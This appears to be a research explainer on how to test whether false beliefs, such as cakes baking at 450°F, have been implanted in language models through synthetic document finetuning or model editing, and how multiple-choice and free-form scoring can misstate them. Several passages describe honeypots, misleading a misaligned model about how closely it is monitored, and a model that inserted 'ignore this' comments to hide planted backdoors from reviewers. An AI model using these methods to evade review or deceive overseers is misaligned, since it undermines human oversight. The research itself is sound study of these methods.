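# Multiple-Choice and Free-Form Tests for Implanted Beliefs in Language Models

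## What an implanted belief is and what a measurement of it should capture

An implanted belief is a claim, usually a false one, that researchers have deliberately made a language model assert or act on. One example is the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Most recipes use 350°F, and a model trained on many recipes will give that temperature. Researchers can alter the model so that it treats 450°F as correct, and they then have to test whether the change worked.

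Researchers could ask a model what temperature to bake a cake at, offer two options, 350°F and 450°F, and record which one it picks. This is a forced-choice probe, usually written as a multiple-choice question. Or they could ask for a cake recipe without mentioning temperature and check what oven temperature the model gives. This produces a free-form answer, which the model writes without being shown any options. The two answers may disagree. A model could pick 450°F from the list and then write a recipe for a 350°F oven, or the reverse, and researchers would have to decide which answer counts as evidence of what the model believes.

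The example comes from safety research connected with the AI company Anthropic. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, implanted it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted it in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta with downloadable weights. In their version, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. Asking whether a model believes the cake fact therefore involves several questions, since it might accept the oven temperature but reject the frozen butter.

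### Three ways to implant a claim

The easiest way to implant a belief is to write the claim into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 system prompts, as convincing as it could make them, and kept the one that produced the most belief. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Everything it had learned about cakes is still there, and the claim affects its answers only while the prompt is present.

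A second family of methods changes selected weights directly. These methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (cake, baking temperature, 350°F), and try to replace the object. Slocum and colleagues used one called AlphaEdit. It first searches for a layer of the network that holds the existing fact, then records that layer's activations (the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text) for the subject, the old object and the new one. Finally, it looks for a small change Δ to one weight matrix W that makes the subject lead to the new object. To protect other knowledge, AlphaEdit accepts only changes that satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is a matrix of activations from a large body of unrelated text (here 20,000 Wikipedia samples). Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the edited matrix gives the same output as before on that text.

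This suits a swap like 350°F for 450°F better than a story. To implant the whole cake bundle, Slocum and colleagues had to split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrite each one as a subject, an old object and a new object. Short rewrites lost the context that connects the claims, and long ones added noise to the activations that the edit works on. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) says that, in practice, such editing changes the output for one prompt from an undesired answer to a desired one. This may or may not change anything else in the model.

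The third method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), goes back to how the model learned about cakes in the first place, which was by reading. In the version of Wang and colleagues it runs like this:

1. The researchers supply a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. From it they derive a list of key facts.
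2. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles or academic papers.
3. The model turns each type into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It critiques and revises every document, to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.
5. The researchers train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more of the text it first learned from.

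The revision step looked very important at first. Two months after publication, Wang and colleagues found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted that context. With the bug fixed, revision still helps, but less than it first seemed to.

Models trained on the synthetic documents alone tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model would associate mentioning the fact with the tag. The synthetic documents for each fact total 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), at about 500 tokens per document, and cost roughly $80 to generate.

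The researchers write universe contexts in pairs, one for the false claim and one for the truth. They generate the test questions from the same pair, so the training material and the test share a source.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined prompting with SDF. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in a tagged slot of the prompt before it. The aim is a model that believes whatever anyone later puts in the slot, without a new training run for each fact.

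### How far the claim lies from what the model knows

False claims vary in how much of a model's training data they contradict, from none of it to nearly all of it. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 claims into four categories based on a rough judgement of how hard each would be to implant.

| Category | Example of an implanted claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | An uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed | Nothing in the training text, which ends earlier |
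| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports the model has read |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge, repeated everywhere |

The cake claim is one of nine in the egregious group; the other groups have five each. The egregious group also includes an inverse-cube law of gravity and the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places, both of which seem much harder to believe than a claim about a hot oven. The categories are a guide to difficulty and probably not much more.

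They matter for measurement because a model's initial inclination to believe the false claims differs between the groups. Wang and colleagues picked newsworthy true events for the after-cutoff group, and newsworthy events tend to be surprising. An unedited model, one with nothing implanted, can therefore find the false version more likely than the true one, so a high score on such a claim may owe little to the implanting.

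### Belief as consistent behaviour

Wang and colleagues define belief in a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide ...", a definition they call loose. Sutradhar and Roger likewise say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. On this definition, choosing 450°F or writing a recipe that uses it is behavior in only one of many contexts, and does not by itself amount to belief. A test is good to the extent that it predicts the model's behavior in the other contexts.

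Slocum and colleagues add the idea of belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They ask whether the model uses the fact in tasks where it is only indirectly relevant, whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument, and whether the activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements. Sutradhar and Roger are stricter in that they count it as a failure if their model goes along with a fact but cites the prompt as its source, since someone who knows how hot an oven should be does not normally credit the instructions they were just given.

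Whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is an open question. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that a language model is more like a simulator of agents than an agent. It learned from text by many authors, and on this view beliefs belong only to whichever author it is imitating at the moment. An edit to a belief about cakes then has no clear target, because nobody has specified whose belief should change. The model might write 450°F in the voice of a catering manual and 350°F in the voice of a home cook without contradicting itself. But Hase and colleagues also note that training on human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers, which pushes a model towards a somewhat coherent view of its own, though they say nobody knows how far. So when an implanted claim fails to carry over to a new context, the problem may be the implanting method, the model's general ability to stay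 consistent, or the assumption that there was one set of beliefs to change.

They also raise the problem that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. It can give the answer "450°F" a probability of 80%, or it can write, with near certainty, "450°F, I am 80% sure". An edit may change one without changing the other. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of the listed options would detect a change in the first, while someone reading the model's free-form answer would see only a change in the second.

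Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. The usual way to elicit people's honest beliefs is to let them bet, but this doesn't work for a model because it cannot receive winnings. They propose looking inside the network for a representation that is accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences and rewordings, uniform across subjects, and used when the model decides what to write. They accept that current models may have no such representation, in which case talk of belief would probably not be very useful. The accuracy standard fits implanted falsehoods poorly, though they ask for it only as a starting point. Coherence and use carry over well to behavioural tests. A model that believes the right oven temperature is 450°F should say so however the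 question is worded, and should set the oven to that temperature.

More recent evidence favours talk of belief, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded prompts to a range of models about each of 500 cases, in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden player in the game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a rating or a multiple-choice range, and some for a decision or a bet. They then asked whether one hidden number z per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision j they assumed

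logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the log of the odds p/(1 − p), and α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty that counts something as a belief only if a model's answers agree across related questions, points the same way, with larger models passing its consistency checks more often.

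This gives some support to the hope that different question formats measure the same underlying thing. But Smolin and Wilder studied no implanted beliefs, and they set aside the question of whether being predictable in this way amounts to belief. A falsehood recently added through 40,000 documents could easily be spread less evenly through a model than something it learned over the whole of its training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether SDF worked is essentially the same problem as checking whether any model holds any belief. Knowing exactly what went into the training does not solve this problem, because the model may still be playing a role, or may believe the claim in one context and not in another.

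### Overstating and understating

The basic score in this field is the implanted belief rate, the share of scored responses that fit the implanted claim rather than the true one. If r is the rate in the altered model and r₀ is the rate in the unedited model on the same test, the belief change on that test is r − r₀. A forced-choice probe overstates the change if its r − r₀ is larger than the reference test's, and understates it if smaller.

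Suppose the cake model picks 450°F in 90% of two-option questions, up from 5% before training, and writes 450°F in 60% of its recipes, up from zero. The change is 85 points on the questions and 60 points in the recipes, so the questions overstate the change by 25 points if recipes are the standard. Subtracting the score from before training matters most for events after the model's knowledge cutoff. If an unedited model already picks the false version 60% of the time, a final score of 90% reflects a change of only 30 points.

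No test measures a model's belief directly, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. They can use the model's free-form answers to direct questions, the reasoning it writes before answering, its use of the claim in practical tasks, or its resistance to counterarguments. These measures can disagree. When Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about inverse-cube gravity, it used the false law to solve a physics problem, yet recognised the true law when it read descriptions of both and reasoned about which was right. If a multiple-choice score fell between those two results, it would be correct to say both that it understated the belief relative to the physics problem and that it overstated the belief relative to the comparison of the two laws.

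How to measure an implanted belief depends on what the belief is for. Some researchers build model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a flaw or a false picture of their situation to study the effects. These researchers need the belief to shape the model's behavior throughout long tasks, and choosing the implanted answer on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that it does. The same is true for alignment evaluations that depend on a model falsely believing that nobody is testing it.

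Auditors use implanted beliefs to test whether their methods can find a hidden problem, and to set honeypots, which are situations that tempt a misaligned model into giving itself away. A honeypot may work even if the model barely believes the implanted claim. Wang and colleagues taught a model that human reviewers always skip code under a comment telling them to ignore it, and instructed the model to plant backdoors. The model sometimes put such comments in its code, even though it almost always identified the claim as false when shown the true and false versions together. They also suggest misleading a misaligned model about how closely its operators watch it, and note that making it uncertain would be enough.

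Removing hazardous knowledge is perhaps the most demanding use of implanted beliefs. A developer can train a model on false instructions for making a poison, say, so that anyone who gets past its refusals gets a recipe that does not work. An attacker will ask for the full method and may question the model further if something looks wrong. If the model picks the false ingredient from four options but writes out the real ones on request, the training has failed.

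## How multiple-choice questions score a belief

To measure a model's belief in the cake claim, researchers write a multiple-choice question, show it to the model, record its answer, and average the results over many such questions. Their choices at each step can move the score by several points even if the model doesn't change.

### One cake question from start to finish

A two-option question covers a point on which the true and false universe contexts disagree, such as the right oven temperature for a cake. The researchers list the two answers, A. 350°F and B. 450°F, and Slocum and colleagues also tell the model to reply with just the letter.

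There are two ways to read the answer. Researchers can let the model reply and record the letter, which scores 1 for the implanted claim and 0 for the true one. Or they can look at the probability the model gives to each possible first token of its reply. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.60, with the other 0.10 spread over openings such as "The" or "Sure". The normalised probability of the implanted claim is then

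0.60 / (0.30 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

The recorded letter would probably be B, for a score of 1, and the model's considerable doubt would disappear from the result.

Slocum and colleagues used normalised log probabilities to measure how plausible each of their 24 false claims was to the unedited model. These scores predicted fairly well how much the model would accept each claim after SDF, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were much weaker predictors.

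A single question is weak evidence of belief because its wording may favour one answer. Slocum and colleagues use 40 two-option questions for each claim. If the model picks the implanted answer in 36 of them, its score is 90%. The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 40 questions is about 5 points at a score of 90% and 8 points at 50%. A gap of 5 points between two implanting methods on a single claim is therefore weak evidence that one works better. The average also doesn't show on which questions the model rejected the implanted answer. A score of 75% on the cake bundle could come from a model that accepts the oven temperature in every wording and rejects the quarter cup of vanilla, or from one that answers inconsistently about every detail.

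### Three tests and what each can detect

Wang and colleagues use three tests that make the model choose. The tests differ in whether the model sees the true version and whether it can reason before it answers.

| Test | What the model sees | True version present? | Reasoning first? | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A question and four options | Sometimes | No | 25% |
| MCQ Distinguish | A question and two options | Yes | No | 50% |
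| Context Comparison | Both universe contexts in full | Yes, at length | Yes | 50% |

MCQ Knowledge counts an answer as correct if it matches the implanted claim, and the true answer may not be among the options. Suppose the implanted claim is that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and the options are 400°F, 425°F, 450°F and 475°F. A model that firmly believes the right temperature is 350°F cannot choose it, so it might pick 400°F as the nearest option or guess which answer is expected. A low score on such questions suggests that the model never absorbed the claim. A high score shows only that the model connects cakes with 450°F, which it could do after reading thousands of documents and believing none of them.

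Adding "none of these" to the list lets the model reject all the other answers. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 benchmarks against a 19-rule rubric from education research, which advises against "none of the above" because it can mislead. They accept its use when the aim is to let the model abstain, as it is here. The extra option takes almost no extra compute, but it lowers the chance level from 25% to 20%, and the scores can't be compared with older ones. Some models may also choose it as the cautious answer, so the unedited model has to take the new version too.

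MCQ Distinguish presents 350°F and 450°F as the two options, so it measures which of them the model prefers. It can't detect a third answer, such as 375°F or "it depends on the cake". The options also reveal what is in dispute, which a user's request for a recipe would not do.

In Context Comparison, which Wang and colleagues called Generative Distinguish, the model reads both descriptions and reasons about which is more likely to be true. They consider it their most stringent test because it alerts the model that one version may be fake and then lets it reason before answering. The model judges each description as a whole, so the vinegar and frozen butter could lead it to reject a temperature that it would have accepted alone. Style may also matter. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents in layman's language, belief fell on some tests, particularly this one, whose descriptions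 are highly technical. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear.

### Guessing, and the unedited model's score

A model that knew nothing about cakes would still pick the implanted answer in about a quarter of four-option questions. The traditional correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. The score s is then k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance level, and solving for k gives

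k = (s − c) / (1 − c).

After correcting for guessing, a score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. Examiners get the same result by deducting a third of a mark for every wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues found that unedited models score above the 25% expected from even guessing on MCQ Knowledge, because they can sometimes work out the expected answer from the context or phrasing. For example, a question about why professionals use "such high heat" for cakes nearly reveals the answer. If an unedited model scores 40% for this reason, the formula gives it one-fifth of the score for full belief, even though nobody has implanted the claim.

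On MCQ Distinguish, the formula can go wrong in the other direction. An unedited model that picks 450°F in 5% of two-option questions is not guessing, because it has learned that the answer is 350°F, and the formula gives it a belief score of −0.90. Correcting both scores before comparing them doesn't help. The difference becomes (r − r₀)/(1 − c), which is the plain difference multiplied by a constant. With two options the constant is 2, so a rise from 5% to 90% becomes a rise of 170 points instead of 85.

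Subtracting the unedited model's score is usually better. It removes the effect of clues in the wording, along with any initial preference for the false version of a surprising event. But if the unedited model already scores 80%, the score can't rise by more than 20 points, however well the implanting works. Subtraction also removes an artefact completely only if the artefact adds the same amount to both scores, and the artefacts below often don't.

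### A preference for a letter or a position

Models may favour option A regardless of its content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers moved the correct answer to the same position in every question and measured accuracy again. Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

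A further test checked whether the letter or the position was responsible. Removing the letters and having GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option cut the spread between positions, measured as a standard deviation, from 5.5 points to 1.0. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, left the spread at 5.1. So for GPT-3.5 most of the preference was for the letter itself, though some other models kept a clear preference for positions. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not reduce the preference, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only a little. The effect also appeared with two options, the format of MCQ Distinguish. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly a reason to check newer ones.

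A model's bias towards one letter can distort a before-and-after difference, depending on where the implanted answer sits. Suppose a model favours B and the researchers always put the implanted answer, 450°F, there. The unedited model prefers 350°F so strongly that the bias has no effect, and it scores 0%. If weak training leaves the model undecided, the bias determines every answer and the score rises to 100%. The difference greatly overstates the change in belief, and subtracting the 0% baseline removes none of the bias. If 450°F were always at A, the same bias would hide the change. Randomizing the positions mostly turns the bias into noise, but it also pulls the score of a nearly undecided model towards 50%.

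The remedy is to ask each question in both orders. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter, π, times its belief in the option's content, q. The odds of 450°F against 350°F in the two orders are then

(π_B/π_A) · (q₄₅₀/q₃₅₀) and (π_A/π_B) · (q₄₅₀/q₃₅₀).

If we multiply the odds from the two answer orders and take the square root, the letter preference cancels. For example, if a model gives 450°F a normalised probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.50 in the other, the odds are 4 and 1. The combined odds are 2, which is a probability of 0.67.

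This doubles the number of calls, from 40 to 80. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option at every letter once. Zheng and colleagues also offer PriDe, a method that needs fewer calls because it estimates the letter preference from around 5% of the questions and removes it from the rest. With 40 short questions per claim, the calls it saves are hardly worth the extra work.

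### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading the first token's probabilities takes little compute, but the model may go on to write a different answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the full written answer in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 survey questions on public issues, each with its options in ten different orders, and the MMLU exam questions.

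On the survey questions, the models' first tokens and written answers disagreed up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and about 13% for the largest. Refusals and replies that begin with a pleasantry explain much of this disagreement. On MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens, while Mixtral, the most accurate of the six models, scored 66.3% and 65.9%. Stricter instructions to begin with a letter reduced the disagreement for most models but did not eliminate it. Adding a sample question with the answer "C" to the prompt increased the disagreement, and the largest Llama 2 model's first token then favoured C about 85% of the time.

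If the first token is unrelated to the written answer in a share m of questions, for both the unedited and the altered model, the measured change is about 1 − m times the true change. The mismatch therefore usually makes the change look smaller than it is. But the error can go either way if the implanting changes how the model opens its replies, and training a chat model on 40,000 documents could easily do that. Rescaling the probabilities of the listed letters to sum to 1 can hide the problem. A model that gives A a probability of 0.002 and B 0.006, and puts nearly everything else on the start of a refusal, scores as 75% in favour of B. Researchers who use probabilities should at least report how much of the total falls on the listed letters.

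Reading the whole reply avoids this. Wang, Ma and colleagues also found that written answers changed less than first tokens when they shuffled the options, in five of the six models, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust too. This method needs a few more tokens and some way of sorting the replies. Simple string matching sorted only 55% of the survey replies correctly, while a small model trained on about 1,000 labelled examples sorted 99% correctly. The method also loses the graded information in the probabilities, though sampling several replies to each question recovers some of it.

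### Answering without seeing the question

A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that in 11 of 12 cases, models given only the options did better than always choosing the most common answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the right answer this way. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options all came from a language model.

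The last figure is the most worrying for belief tests, because researchers also generate those questions automatically. But it comes from a model trained on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the same model scored 41% with training and 23% without. A model that can exploit such cues also may not do so when it can see the question.

Some success at answering from the options alone is harmless. A model that sees four oven temperatures can infer that the question is about baking, and then it is answering more or less the intended question. *BenchMarker* separates such cases from shortcuts by having three strong models answer from the options and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut only when they pick the right option but guess the wrong question. Its best judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of items.

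Suppose cues lead the model to pick the implanted answer on a share g of the questions, whatever it believes, and that on the rest it picks that answer at its true rate, b after implanting and b₀ before. The scores are then g + (1 − g)b and g + (1 − g)b₀, and their difference is (1 − g)(b − b₀). The cues raise both scores but shrink the measured change, so with g at 20%, a real change of 60 points shows up as 48. A cue can also inflate the measured change if only the altered model can use it. Because the test questions share a source with the training documents, an option may repeat a phrase that the altered model has seen thousands of times and the unedited model has never seen. The altered model could then pick that option because the phrase is familiar.

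Running the options without the question on both models takes another 40 short calls per model and shows how large the problem is. Having the same writer produce all the options in the same style also helps. Rewriting the options to be harder is risky. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong answers, and Balepur and colleagues found that this introduced implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer. A cake question that offers 375°F as a wrong answer would have the second problem, since some cakes do bake at that temperature.

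### Removing the options

All of these artefacts come from giving the model a list of answers. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that picking an answer and producing one are separate skills. They estimate that only about 7% of ChatGPT queries involve judging or comparing given answers. If belief means consistent behaviour across many contexts, multiple-choice questions test it in a context that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

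Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as a replacement for multiple choice. The model answers the question without being shown any options, and a second model checks whether the answer matches a reference answer. The cake claim would have two reference answers, 450°F and 350°F.

They tested this on hard mathematics problems, where software can check the written answers exactly. They measured agreement with the true grades using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small matching model, and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model got credit for an answer it could not produce by itself. They also showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. This method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer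 matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it was often wrong about which questions the model could answer. An average over 40 belief questions could mislead in the same way.

Multiple choice does not necessarily overstate implanted beliefs, even though it can overstate knowledge in an exam. An exam question lists the right answer, which helps a model that could not have produced it. MCQ Distinguish lists both the implanted answer and the true one, and seeing the true one, 350°F, may help the model recover what it knew before. Overstatement is much more likely when the true answer is missing, as in some MCQ Knowledge questions.

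Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options. It loses this advantage on belief questions that ask for a single letter. The method also needs questions with one specific answer, and Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their exam questions for lacking one. "What temperature should the oven be?" would pass this filter, but a model might reply "anywhere from 350°F to 450°F", and the researchers did not test how well their matching models handle vague or multiple answers.

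## How free-form answers are turned into a score

When a model writes its own answer about baking a cake, it may set the oven to 450°F, set it to 350°F, or explain how to cream the butter without giving a temperature. Researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge model, label each answer as fitting the implanted claim, the true claim or neither. The final score depends heavily on how they tell the judge to treat answers that give no temperature.

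### From the universe contexts to a rate

Wang and colleagues drew their free-form questions from the same universe contexts as the multiple-choice ones, and the altered model wrote an answer to each. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used 40 open questions and took one answer per question. The model they tested had been trained on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task) as acceptable. Sutradhar and Roger used six to eight questions per test on each of 25 facts.

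The judge then reads descriptions of both worlds, the question and the answer. Slocum and colleagues call the two descriptions Phenomenon 1 and Phenomenon 2, and have the judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, reason before it picks a label. If f answers fit the false claim, t fit the true one and a are ambiguous, the implanted belief rate with ambiguous answers discarded is

f / (f + t).

Four tests have separate judge instructions. Open-Ended Belief uses direct questions about the claim. The downstream tasks require a piece of work in which the claim matters, such as code for a smart oven. The causal questions are about a consequence of the claim, such as safety rules in bakery kitchens, without mentioning the claim. The Fermi questions call for a rough estimate of a related quantity, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment.

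| Test | Do the instructions name the false version? | Label for an answer that mentions neither version |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Ended Belief | No | Ambiguous |
| Downstream tasks | No | Ambiguous, as in all doubtful cases |
| Causal implications | Yes | True claim, as a rule |
| Fermi estimates | Yes | Ambiguous |

Under the causal rule, Slocum and colleagues treat silence about an implanted claim as a sign that the model still holds the ordinary view, because the claims are often strange and a model that has never encountered them will not bring them up. This works well for an unedited model. But a model that fully believed that ovens should be set to 450°F might write a page on kitchen safety without giving a temperature, and the judge would then record it as believing in 350°F.

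Under the Fermi instructions, the judge should not treat the omission of a detail as evidence for either belief. An answer counts as belief in the truth only if it states a true detail, such as 350°F or room-temperature butter. The instructions mark this rule as an important change, which suggests that the researchers adapted them from the causal version after seeing the judge make mistakes. In one of the instructions' examples, an answer about the energy use of commercial ovens gives no temperatures, so the Fermi judge should call it ambiguous, while the causal judge would probably count it as belief in the truth.

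The causal instructions define an ambiguous label, but the template for the final answer offers only the other two, so some unclear answers may get one of those instead. The Open-Ended judge should mark an answer as ambiguous if it contains invented details that match neither world. An answer that recommends 400°F is therefore excluded from the score, even though the model has arguably moved towards the implanted claim. When an answer mixes the two worlds, such as a 450°F oven with soft butter, the downstream and Fermi judges label it by the details they consider most important.

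### One set of answers, two scores

Suppose a model writes 100 answers about cakes. The implanted claim appears in 30, the true one in 10, and neither in 60. If the researchers discard the 60, the implanted belief rate is 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%. If they count the 60 as belief in the truth, the rate is 30 / 100 = 30%. Most readers would infer a strong belief from the first rate and a weak one from the second, even though both come from the same answers. If an unedited model never gives the false claim, the measured belief change is 75 points under the first rule and 30 under the second.

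The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if the model would have said 450°F in none of the 60 silent answers when pressed, to 90%, if it would have said so in all of them. Discarding these answers means assuming that they would split three to one, like the answers in which the model did take a side. That may be roughly right, but nothing in the data supports it.

Discarding answers also makes the score noisier. With 40 questions and the same proportions, only 16 answers remain, and the standard error of a 75% score rises from about 7 percentage points to 11.

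A gap between a model's causal score and its Fermi score is hard to interpret by itself, because part of the gap may come from the judge's instructions. Comparing two implanting methods on the same test is safer. Sutradhar and Roger divide by all the fact–question pairs, so every model they compare has the same denominator. Publishing all three shares, here 30%, 10% and 60%, is probably best, since a reader can compute either rate from them.

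Sutradhar and Roger's results include a real case of a coding rule changing a score. In one experiment, they trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, with 500 documents for each, and then put 80 new false facts in its prompt. The trained model went along with the new facts in 57% of its answers. They count an answer as belief only if it also doesn't cite the prompt as its source, which was true of 32% of answers. For the unedited model, the two figures were 30% and 8%. The choice of rule changes the trained model's score by 25 points, but training raises the score by a similar amount under either rule (27 and 24 points), so subtracting the unedited model's score removes most of the rule's effect. Subtraction would not remove it in the cake example, where the unedited model scores zero under both rules.

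### Refusals

Models often decline to answer questions about recent events because they treat the event as later than their knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues found that finetuned models declined such questions about 20% of the time and unedited models about 50%. Models declined when the event came before the cutoff as well as after it. Wang and colleagues therefore report Open-Ended Belief only over the questions that a model answered.

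The two scores therefore cover different questions. Out of 40, the finetuned model answers 32 and the unedited model 20, so between 12 and 20 of the finetuned model's answers have no counterpart from the unedited model. The questions an unedited model answers are also unlikely to be a random half. They may be the ones whose wording reveals the most, or the ones about the parts of the story that are easiest to guess.

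Suppose both models are asked 40 questions. The finetuned model answers 32 and gives the false version in 28 of them, while the unedited model answers 20 and gives the false version in 14. Among answered questions, the rates are 87.5% and 70%, a change of 17.5 points. Among all 40 questions, the rates are 70% and 35%, a change of 35 points.

Both figures have flaws. Training that turns "I don't know about that" into "the uprising failed" has clearly implanted something, but the conditional score leaves it out. The score with the full denominator mixes a change in what the model believes with a change in its willingness to answer, because a refusal doesn't show that the model believes the truth. Researchers could report refusals separately and also compare the models on the questions that both answered. Here, that comparison would rest on only 12 to 20 questions, unless they sampled each question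 several times.

### Questions that give the claim away

The wording of a free-form question can still supply possible answers. In one question testing an implanted belief about a Kansas vote, Slocum and colleagues ask whether an abortion amendment was "passed or defeated", which is a two-option multiple-choice question without the letters. Jose and Stastny's sample question asks whether a standards body has published a standard on "specification stress-testing of AI systems", an idea from their invented documents. A model that tends to agree with a user's apparent assumptions could say yes and then make up the details.

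A helpful model asked how frozen butter improves a cake's crumb may well explain how, whether or not it believes this. In their downstream and Fermi instructions, Slocum and colleagues warn the judge not to credit a model for working within the question's premise. Their Open-Ended instructions don't include this warning, although direct questions are the most likely to name the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger's indirect questions show how hard it is to remove every hint of the implanted fact. One of their implanted facts is that Canada's capital is New York City, located in the Himalayas. A downstream task asks for a travel itinerary for "Canada's capital", keeping altitude in mind. The question doesn't mention New York, but hardly anyone planning a trip to Ottawa would ask about altitude. Running the same questions on the unedited model reveals some of this effect, because that model will follow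 some of the hints too.

### Sampling temperature

Researchers also choose how randomly the model writes. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score z, and samples each token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model samples from its own distribution, and as T approaches 0 it always takes the most likely token.

Suppose a model would write 450°F with probability 0.6 and 350°F with probability 0.4. At a sampling temperature of 1, the answer is 450°F in 60% of samples. This rises to about 69% at a sampling temperature of 0.5 and to 100% near 0. Low sampling temperatures therefore push each question's score towards 0% or 100% and hide the model's uncertainty, much as recording only the chosen letter does in a multiple-choice test. Sutradhar and Roger sample at temperature 1, which is better for measuring belief.

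The price is noise, and repeated sampling only partly cures it. With Q questions and m answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / Q,

where σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² the variance between answers to the same question. If the model is undecided in the same way on all 40 questions, eight answers to each cut the standard error from about 8 points to 3. If it always says 450°F on 24 of the questions and always 350°F on the other 16, extra answers don't help at all, and only more questions would.

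### Bringing up the topic is not believing it

Slocum and colleagues use "salience" to mean an SDF model's tendency to mention the implanted topic unprompted, and they tested for it separately from belief. They asked questions closely related to the topic, questions distantly related to it, and unrelated questions containing words that might trigger a mention of it. They counted every mention, whether it agreed with the implanted claim or with the truth.

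One of their claims was that a US advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In their examples of unprompted mentions, the model cites treatments like Relyvrio when advising someone on choosing a career in health policy, and puts the drug's trial results into the plot when helping with a novel.

In another test, the researchers told models that they had recently been finetuned on some information and asked what it was. The models named the implanted topic about as often when the researchers called the information true as when they called it false. This suggests the topic was prominent in the model whether or not the model believed the claim. Asking for "surprising beliefs" also worked well, probably because the synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does.

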